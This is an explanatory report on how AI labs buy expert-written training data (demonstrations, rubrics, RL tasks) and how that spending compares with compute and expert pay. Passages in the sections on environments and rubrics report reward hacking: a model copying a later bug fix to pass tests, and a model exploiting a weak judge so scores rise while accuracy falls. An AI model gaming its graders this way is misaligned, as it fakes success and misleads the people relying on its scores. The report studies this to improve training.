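# Paid expert data as a labor input to frontier AI

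## What do paid experts make, and how does a model learn from it?

Expert data is training or test material that people are paid to make or judge using their professional knowledge. Companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy it. The experts include doctors, lawyers, engineers, bankers, scientists and now people in many other trades. Some work directly for an AI company. Others work through data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI or Scale AI, which recruit professionals and sell their work, or tasks built from it, to the developers.

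Nearly all of this material enters late in a model's training. The first stage, pre-training, needs hardly any paid experts. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Experts wrote plenty of that text, but they wrote it for other people and for their own reasons. The resulting model continues text. Given a patient's question, it may well continue with three more patients' questions, because that is how a page on a health forum goes on. Post-training follows, and its purpose is to make the model useful and skilled at tasks.

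### Demonstrations and preference judgments

The basic method for post-training dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described a few months before it launched ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the pre-trained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI.

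The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are worked examples of a task done well, for about 13,000 prompts. A prompt is whatever the user types in. Training on demonstrations works much as pre-training does, in that the model learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a request followed by a good reply. The weakness of this kind of imitation is that the model sees one good answer and no bad ones, and the example doesn't show which sentences the author thought essential and which were there to be polite.

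It also ties the model to what the expert wrote down, which can be much less than experts know. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had physicians answer 285 cases and other physicians mark the answers against 30 criteria per case. The average answer met about 10 of them. More than half of the doctors in that exercise were residents, and some criteria may be things a busy doctor leaves unsaid. Still, physicians as a group could evidently list far more of what belongs in an answer than one of them typically wrote.

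Choosing between answers is quicker than writing one. The InstructGPT contractors next ranked the model's own answers, between four and nine at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and each comparison is a preference judgment: this answer over that one. OpenAI used these judgments to fit a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. A formula known to statisticians as the Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

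P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person picks A. If A is one point ahead, it gives 73%, and if A is two points ahead, 88%. (A's reward minus B's is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A.) Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the person's choice is two points ahead, the penalty is 0.13. If it is two points behind, the penalty is 2.13 and the correction is stronger.

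The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on another 31,000 prompts without human labels, since the reward model now scored answers in place of the contractors. They penalized the model for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model, because a model trained too hard to maximize reward learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

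One weakness of preference judgments is that people disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Another is that the judgments come without reasons, so the reward model has to infer why one answer was preferred, and the inference can be wrong. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models that come to rely on length and formatting.

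### Why the labs turned to specialists

OpenAI chose its contractors by testing how well they spotted harmful output and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. A careful person with no professional qualification can do both. The prompts also suited such a person, since close to half asked for general writing and about a tenth for brainstorming.

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of the people who do this work today for a feature in The Verge. 凤凰网 published it in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). In his account, training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that were very good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for real work. Software was the exception, because a model could test whether its code compiled and try again without human help. No such test exists for financial analysis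 or advertising copy, so AI companies set out to create tests by paying professionals to write down in detail what counts as doing the job well.

Material for RL was also scarce. Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that pre-training had the whole internet to draw on, while RL needs a steady supply of tasks, most of which people must build from scratch. Hiring grew accordingly. Mercor says it took on 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which describes them marking financial memos and legal briefs against detailed criteria. That figure includes both finance specialists and people whose expertise is speaking two languages. Job advertisements that Dzieza collected also sought chefs, private detectives and police chiefs.

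### Rubrics, and one example from start to finish

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria by which someone, or something, scores an answer to an open-ended task. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues tested at Scale AI, a judging model checks each criterion separately and returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the weights:

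reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight and c is its score, either 1 or 0. The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a task with 20 criteria counts no more than a task with 7.

Suppose a physician writes a task in which a 67-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The physician adds five criteria. The model then produces two answers. Answer A tells her to avoid ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk, suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen), and says to get help at once if her stools turn black. Answer B says that ibuprofen is fine for a few days if she takes it with food, and mentions paracetamol as an alternative.

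| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | 10 | met | not met |
| Does not advise her to stop or skip her warfarin | 8 | met | met |
| Suggests paracetamol as the usual first choice | 5 | met | met |
| Names a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care | 4 | met | not met |
| Mentions that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | 3 | not met | not met |
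| Reward | 30 | 27/30 = 0.90 | 13/30 = 0.43 |

How do two numbers change a model? A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's reward counts only in comparison with the group's average. The average here is 0.67, so answer A stands 0.23 above it and answer B 0.23 below. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. With only two answers that step turns any gap, large or small, into the same pair of opposite numbers, which is one reason to use bigger groups. DeepSeek drew 64 answers per question, and Gunjal and colleagues 16.)

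The update raises the probability of the tokens in answer A and lowers the probability of the tokens in answer B. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so the warning about black stools is reinforced no more than "sorry to hear about your knee." The warning is reinforced more than the sympathy only over many answers to many prompts, because it appears more consistently in high-scoring answers.

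Gunjal and colleagues compared this with the older methods, using a small open model and 1,000 medical prompts held back for testing. The model scored 20.4% after training to imitate expert answers, 23.9% after RL with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, and 34.8% after RL with physician-written rubrics. In the rubric run, the judge saw all the criteria and gave one overall mark, which worked somewhat better than the weighted sum. These results call for caution because the test also scored answers by rubric, which favors a model trained on rubrics, and because Scale AI, as a data vendor, has a commercial interest in them. In the same experiment, rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer did about as well as the physicians' rubrics.

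The medical prompts and the physicians' criteria came from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which is the best-known public example of expert-written rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians in 60 countries. Zheng and colleagues repeat the number of physicians and conversations and add that there are 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. That total looks slightly low for a median of 11, since it averages under 10 per conversation. It probably counts each distinct criterion once, even though some recur, such as the 34 "consensus" criteria that apply across many conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive points for something an answer should contain or negative points for something it should not. *PRBench*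 (2025) offers similar expert-written criteria for law and finance.

HealthBench also shows how much experts disagree when they grade against a checklist. OpenAI had 186 of the physicians mark whether answers met specific consensus criteria, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a prompt was ambiguous or left out information, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This is mildly good news for buyers of expert data, because an author can fix a vague prompt. A judging model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

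*Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate medical AI, checked the 1,135 criteria of a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, against clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria that concerned medicine rather than matters such as formatting, guideline passages supported 881 and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the checking and people reviewed its work, so the exact numbers may be off. If they are roughly right, much of what the criteria contain was already in print, and the physicians contributed at least partly by choosing what mattered for the case at hand.

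### Tasks, graders and environments

A rubric scores an answer, but much professional work consists of doing things, such as searching files, filling in a spreadsheet or fixing a program. To train a model for such work, developers give it tasks in an RL environment, a simulated setting such as a code repository or a copy of a business application. Each task has a prompt and a grader, which is the test, program or judging model that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One environment they describe is a clone of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and a program compares the result with a reference solution.

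Software engineers build the environment, and professionals supply the work done in it. According to Kourabi and Patel, contractors design the tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade attempts themselves. Dzieza describes projects that Mercor calls "world-building," in which lawyers, consultants or bankers get dedicated email accounts and calendars and role-play a team in their own profession. They produce a hundred or more documents about, say, a fictional mining company considering a move into data centers. A second team then uses those documents to write tasks that the model cannot yet do, along with the rubrics and ideal answers.

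Models can also learn by imitating demonstrations. Barber and Denain heard that this remains practical when someone can easily demonstrate a task well but nobody can build a reliable grader for it. Some experts also write out every step behind an answer in the style of a chatbot's internal reasoning, so that the model can imitate the steps as well as the answer.

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, getting a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code repository, in which a human programmer has already fixed it. The model then passes every test by copying the fix, and it learns to copy. Founders of environment companies said that fixing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

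Rubrics also have flaws that a model can exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, trained a small model on medical and science prompts using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and kept a panel of three much stronger judges out of the training. The reward from the weaker judge climbed steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then flattened. At each checkpoint, the team looked at the criteria that the weaker judge had just begun to mark as met. In the medical run, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of these (by weight) early on and 65% by the end. When the team trained with a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

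The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Suppose the physician in the warfarin example had written one criterion that required the answer both to mention that paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect and to tell her to have her clotting checked. An answer that does only the first should get nothing, but a weak judge will often give it full marks. Experts therefore need to split criteria into single points that can be checked separately.

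A stronger judge did not solve every problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues had strong judges compare the model before and after training, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained version, but judges who hadn't seen it preferred the untrained one. Training had made the answers more complete, but also wordier and less accurate. The rubrics in that experiment had only positive criteria, so adding a false statement did not directly lower an answer's score. Experts can write criteria that penalize false statements, but they have to foresee the problem or go back and look for it.

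### Why expert tasks wear out

GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average, so the model learns from a task only when the rewards differ. A lawyer might spend two days writing a legal problem with a simple pass-or-fail grader. If the model passes every time or fails every time, every reward equals the average and the update is zero.

The useful range of difficulty is narrow at the hard end. If a model passes with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one pass and one failure, is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts is mixed only 28% of the time, and a group of 64 about 73% of the time. This fits what practitioners told Barber and Denain. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3%, or a slightly looser minimum of one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They also wanted a minimum because a task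 that no attempt solves may be broken, unless another expert has solved it without seeing the answer.

As a rule of thumb, one interviewee suggested dropping a task as too easy once the model passes it about 70% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) explains that in a simple version of GRPO, the learning signal grows with p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it peaks at 50%. The signal is still at 84% of its peak when the pass rate is 70%, and falls to 19% when the pass rate is 95%. Since the model can still learn from a task at 70%, dropping it then looks more like a decision about where to use compute.

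Rubric scores are fractions, so two answers seldom tie exactly. But once every answer meets nearly every criterion, the remaining differences in score are small and may come as much from the judge's errors as from the answers. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these differences.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated the process using 6,000 prompts whose starting difficulties were based on a real set of math problems. With groups of eight attempts, the share of groups from which the model learned nothing rose toward 100% over 150 training steps as the model mastered more prompts. The simulation treats each prompt as a separate skill, but in a real model, practice on one task can raise the pass rate on similar tasks, so some will become too easy to be useful for training before they are used.

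Developers therefore keep needing harder tasks as their models improve, and they say so in their orders. Dzieza's interviewees write what the trade calls "stumpers," requests that make the current model fail. One interviewee, a retail specialist who was trying to stump the models with inventory dashboards, said the work sounds easy but is really hard. Test-set builders also filter for difficulty. For ClinConsensus, physicians graded the answers of three leading models, and the team discarded every case with a score above 50%.

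Environments last longer than the tasks inside them. Kourabi and Patel report that developers buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models. A single simulated application can hold hundreds of tasks. Writing a task that is too hard for today's model is not a waste of the expert's time. One person told Barber and Denain that a good collection might mix tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model begins to solve the 0% tasks after some training.

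## How much do AI companies spend on expert data, and how does that compare with compute?

AI companies have to keep buying new tasks because old ones stop being useful. The large labs rarely disclose what they pay, but it can be estimated from their suppliers' revenue, which is easier to find, partly because startups like to tell investors about it. That revenue suggests a market of several billion dollars a year, with each of the biggest labs probably spending between $500 million and $2 billion. Those labs spend several times more on compute, the chips and data centers that train and run their models.

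### From crowdwork to professionals

In 2024 Scale AI took in about $870 million and its rival Surge AI more than $1 billion. Scale had grown through crowdwork, in which large numbers of people did small labeling jobs on its platform, Remotasks. Surge ran a smaller platform and, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature about the industry, recruited more selectively, controlled quality more tightly and paid better. That suited labs that had begun to want careful writing and correct reasoning more than labels in bulk.

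It is uncertain how much more revenue Surge earned than Scale, because Surge had no outside investors and published no accounts. TBPN Digest (2025) puts Surge's revenue nearly $200 million above Scale's, while Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates Surge's revenue at $1.2 billion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts Surge's 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion.

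In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. At that price, the whole company was worth about $29 billion, or 34 times its 2024 revenue. Meta was presumably paying in part to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who took a senior job at Meta as part of the deal.

The deal also gave Scale's other customers a reason to leave, and its rivals a chance to win their business. A lab's orders show what its current model can't do and what it wants the next one to learn, and a competitor now owned half of the company that filled those orders. OpenAI stopped using Scale. Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave, according to a Reuters report cited in Antoine Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*.

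### How to read Mercor's figures

Mercor started in 2023 with hiring software and then moved into training data. By late 2025, it had annualized revenue of roughly $500 million and a valuation of $10 billion, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*.

The best figures for 2026 come from a financial document that the news site The Information obtained. 茄子 (2026) summarizes its report in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (roughly, "The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly made more in half a year than in all of last year"). Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. Its annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June. In November, Mercor's chief executive announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion. Employees could sell some of their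 shares in the round, so not all of the money went to the company (Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

The $614 million is gross revenue, so it includes the share of customer payments that Mercor passes on to contractors, which is about two thirds. *揭秘Mercor* (roughly, "Inside Mercor"; 周, 2026) also reports that proportion. Mercor therefore kept around $200 million to cover its own staff, computing and any profit.

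Gross revenue is the right number for working out what labs spend, since the lab pays the whole bill, but it can mislead when judging the business. A $20 billion valuation is 10 times Mercor's annualized revenue in June, but 30 times the share of that revenue that Mercor keeps.

An annualized figure, or run rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a company growing as fast as Mercor, it can be far from the actual yearly total. A run rate of $2 billion means June brought in about $167 million. The other five months of the half-year must then have averaged about $89 million. If Mercor holds June's pace through December, it will take in about $1.6 billion in 2026. If June included one very large order, the total will be lower. Mercor told investors to expect a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

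(One number in the summary doesn't fit the others. It gives growth of 70% over the first half of 2025, which would put revenue in that half at $361 million. But the summary also has Mercor earning less than $614 million in all of 2025, so sales would have had to fall in the second half, just as the run rate was climbing to $500 million. The 70% is more likely growth over the previous six months.)

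Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company predicts 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If it is right, less than half of what customers pay in 2030 will go to experts, and its revenue will be a less accurate measure of how much expert work the labs buy.

Foody also writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models." Contractors received about $410 million in the first half of 2026, which would be roughly $80 each if split among five million people, so most of them have probably done little or no paid work.

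### Other vendors

Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and now recruits graduates and professionals to train AI. The Information reports that its gross annualized revenue from that work rose to nearly $1 billion in 2026, from $550 million in January and between $5 million and $10 million a year earlier. Turing and Snorkel AI also sell expert-made data. Turing started out supplying software engineers to other companies, and Snorkel AI started out selling software that labels data automatically.

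Investors are also paying high prices for much younger companies. AfterQuery was valued at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (roughly, "Who writes, sells and marks the exam questions for large models?"). In China, startups less than a year old have reached valuations of $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026; roughly, "The hidden world of large-model data"). Z Finance interprets these valuations as bets on a jump in orders the following year, and valuations in general are weak evidence of current spending.

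Money that labs spend on expert data doesn't always reach experts. Z Finance describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed from one subcontractor to another until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Workers labeled the first 5% of the items carefully and padded out the rest. Such subcontracting can also make the market look larger than it is, if each company in the chain counts the same order as revenue.

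### A few large customers

Vendors depend on very few buyers. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from model developers. Sacra attributes Surge's growth mainly to about a dozen frontier labs, most notably OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

Losing a single customer can badly hurt a data vendor, as it did Scale in 2025. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information describes data vendors as important but "not absolutely crucial" to the labs, which sometimes cut their spending on them. She also notes that Scale missed its revenue and profit targets one year.

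Labs can also do the work themselves. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". Using an in-house team saves a lab the vendor's margin and keeps its priorities secret. Vendors still have the advantage of being able to staff a big project quickly.

Mercor is trying to widen its customer base. In a document written to raise money, it forecasts that startups and large companies outside AI will bring in more revenue than the model developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will fall below a third by 2030.

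### What Chinese labs buy from American vendors

The six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The evidence for this figure is thin, since it comes from two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, two of the buyers.

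Reporting by the newsletter ChinaTalk is evidence that American data vendors do business with Chinese labs, but it doesn't confirm the amount. In November 2026 the newsletter linked nine American vendors to work for Chinese labs, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

Mercor's figures suggest that $500 million could be too high. About 2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) (roughly, "Only 2% of revenue comes from China, and US politicians still won't stand for it"), which relays Forbes figures via the New York Post. Mercor's revenue that quarter was below the $614 million it took in over the half-year, so its Chinese sales for the quarter were at most about $12 million, a rate of under $50 million a year. Other vendors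 would have to account for the remaining $450 million or more. Surge might account for much of it, but $450 million would be nearly a third of its reported revenue for 2025.

Z Finance estimates the core Chinese budget for high-end data at 2 billion yuan at most, or about $300 million. That is less than Forbes's estimate of what the six labs spend in the United States alone. The two estimates may cover different things, since Forbes's includes data labeling in general.

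The $500 million figure is nonetheless part of an argument, published by Lawfare, for barring data vendors from selling to Chinese AI companies. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (roughly, "AI billionaires fall out over Mercor") that the founders of two rivals, Scale and Micro1, have criticized Mercor's sales to Chinese companies, and that Mercor's chief executive denies these sales help anyone copy American models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

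### Did labeling cost three times as much as compute?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang calculated that the major data vendors' estimated revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the reported cost of the compute used to train leading models released that year. The vendors included Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and the models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

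The two sums cover very different things. The first is a year of sales by most of an industry, to all its customers and for any purpose. The second is the cost of the final training runs only, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes. Before the final run, which produces the released model, a lab runs many experiments and abandons some runs. The comparison omits that compute, although contractors' work goes into the experiments too.

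If the vendors took in a little over $2 billion in total, as the figures for Scale and Surge suggest, a ratio of 3.1 means that all of those final runs together cost around $700 million. The ratio may also include Google's spending on data but not on compute. Google was Scale's largest customer and one of Surge's main ones, but Zhu and Kang don't name any Gemini models.

Zhu and Kang's estimate of growth has another problem. They found that labeling costs rose by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024 while compute costs rose by a factor of 1.3, and they attribute the first figure largely to Mercor, whose annualized revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million. But $100 million is only about a twentieth of the vendors' total, so Mercor's growth can't have multiplied that total by 88. The figure looks more like an average of each company's growth rate, in which Mercor counts as much as Scale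 does. Zhu and Kang don't expect such rates to continue.

Zhu and Kang also present two case studies. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent about $500,000 on compute for the RL stage of its model MiniMax-M1 and used about 140,000 training samples. Zhu and Kang assume that having a person label each sample would cost $100, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the compute cost. MiniMax didn't report spending that sum. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimate $60,000 for 600 annotations and $360 for compute, a ratio of 167. In both cases, the compute cost covers only additional training of an existing model.

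MiniMax has since gone public, and Epoch AI finds from its accounts that the company spent $142 million on compute for research and development in the first nine months of 2025, the period in which it released MiniMax-M1. The $500,000 run was about a third of 1% of that. Even if MiniMax had paid $14 million for data, 28 times the cost of the run, it would have spent only a tenth as much on data as on research compute.

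As Zhu and Kang's ratio suggests, a small team that trains an open model once, using a known recipe, may well spend more on data than on compute. A frontier lab also needs compute to find the recipe in the first place.

### The unpaid authors of pre-training text

A paper with a similar title makes a quite different claim. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write all the text that a model learns from, most of which developers took from the internet for free. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. The cost of a text is then

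cost = (number of words ÷ 1,800 words per hour) × $3.85

This comes to about $2.14 per thousand words. A 70,000-word novel costs $150, and ten trillion words cost about $21 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel applied the formula to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. It would have cost about 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. They deliberately chose low numbers. For example, their method gives a cost of $85,560 for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, whose 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

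Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers owe writers these sums, which nobody has paid. Their estimate doesn't belong in a calculation of what labs spend on experts, who do get paid and whose work is mostly used after pre-training. It probably wouldn't match what developers would spend if they had to pay for every word, either, because they would surely buy far fewer words.

### What the labs' budgets show

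Contrary to Zhu and Kang, Barber and Denain judged that compute would "still dwarf" spending on RL environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the next year. Barber and Denain compared this with OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026, which was about $19 billion, roughly double the 2025 amount. Anthropic is smaller than OpenAI, but they thought the gap would still be large.

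The costs are much closer for a single task. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL, while most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to buy. Mechanize has an interest in this comparison, since it makes expensive tasks look like a sensible way to avoid wasting compute. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only RL on purchased tasks. Pre-training and experiments take up a lot of the rest of a lab's research compute.

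OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are a firmer starting point than its projections. The company spent about $34 billion, including roughly $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified*, which cites the Financial Times. The projection for 2026 is also about $19 billion, but it covers compute alone, while the 2025 figure includes researchers' pay and all other research and development costs. If research compute was set to double in 2026, it was about $9.5 billion in 2025, or half of the research and development budget. Close to half of OpenAI's total costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

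Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. Of that, $4.1 billion went to training and research compute, $2.7 billion to running models for customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else, which would normally include payments to data vendors. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's projections, but they are good enough to test a ratio of 3.1. If Anthropic had spent 3.1 times as much on data as on training and research compute, its data bill would have been $12.7 billion, more than its estimated total spending.

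Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. It covers serving customers as well as training, so it can't be compared directly with spending on expert data. EconoTimes gives no separate figure for data.

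The filing gives enough information to estimate a rough ceiling on Anthropic's data spending. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in that half-year and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. About $8 billion of that went to everything other than compute and infrastructure, including staff, marketing and data. Future compute bills will be larger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute over the coming years.

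### An estimate of the cost share

The cost share of expert data is the fraction of a lab's development spending that goes to expert data. Development spending here includes research compute, research staff and data, but not the cost of serving customers. No lab publishes all the numbers needed to calculate this share, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts each leading lab's spending on data annotation at roughly $1 billion a year. Vendors' revenue suggests a somewhat lower number for 2025. Surge took in about $1.4 billion and Mercor less than $614 million. Scale had hoped for $2 billion before Google and OpenAI turned away from it; if it only matched its 2024 revenue, it took in $870 million. With that figure for Scale, the three vendors'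 revenue totals a little under $2.9 billion. Split evenly among five big buyers, that is less than $600 million each, and other customers paid some of it. Purchases from smaller vendors and work done in-house could make up the difference. A range of $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year per lab covers both estimates.

For 2026, the calculation doubles this range to $1–2 billion a year. That estimate is fairly generous, but Mercor and Handshake have grown very fast, and Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments alone.

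The other assumptions are these:

- For OpenAI in 2025, development spending is the whole research and development budget of $19 billion, and payments for data are part of it.
- For Anthropic in 2025, it is the $4.1 billion of research compute plus half of the $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The other half stands for sales, administration and similar costs, and is a guess.
- For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, research took 60% of the compute and infrastructure expense, as it did in 2025 on Epoch AI's figures. Half of the other $8 billion was again for development.

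| Lab and period | Development spending | Expert data (assumed) | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $19 billion | $0.5–1 billion | 3–5% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $5.6 billion | $0.5–1 billion | 9–18% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $9.4 billion | $0.5–1 billion | 5–11% |

The full range is therefore about 3% to 18%, and 5% to 10% seems most likely for a large lab. In 2025, AI companies spent between $4 and $19 on research compute for every dollar they spent on expert data.

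The least certain assumption for 2026 is that research took 60% of Anthropic's compute. The company's revenue was 14 times its level a year earlier, so customers may well have used a larger part of the compute. If research took only 30%, the cost share for that half-year rises to between 7% and 15%, still within the full range.

The figure for expert data overstates spending on expert labor because it includes vendors' margins and some work that needs no particular expertise. If contractors at every vendor receive two thirds of the bill, as Mercor's do, their pay is between 2% and 12% of development spending. The figure also understates spending on expert labor because the salaries of lab employees who write tasks and rubrics are counted here as staff costs.

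Expert data's share of these budgets doesn't seem to be growing, even though its vendors are. Mercor is on course to sell at least two and a half times as much in 2026 as in 2025, but it is one of the fastest-growing vendors, and Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense nearly quadrupled in a year. Labs may still depend on the experts even if the share is small, because an inexpensive input can limit what an expensive one produces.

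## What does expert time cost, and is it scarce?

An input can take up a small part of a budget because it is cheap and plentiful, or because the buyer can't get more of it. Pay helps tell these cases apart, since a shortage normally drives pay up. By that test, experts in general don't look scarce. Some earn a great deal per hour, but vendors have signed up far more experts than they have work for, and the people who run the projects find managing experts harder than recruiting them.

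### Hourly pay by field

The highest advertised rates in recent reporting are for lawyers. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives the average at Mercor that month as $110. (Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) has a bigger number in its title, but with an average of $110, very few people can be earning that.)

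Work that needs no professional background pays much less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project that had employed thousands of people at $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16. Dzieza's feature for The Verge describes the Musen work as tagging Instagram videos for Meta.

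| Work | Pay per hour | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, survey median | $15 | 2025 |
| Video tagging through Mercor | $21, cut to $16 | November 2025 |
| Former investment bankers, for OpenAI | $150 | October 2025 |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | October 2026 |
| Condensed-matter physicists | up to $170 | October 2026 |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | October 2026 |
| Average at Mercor | $110 | October 2026 |

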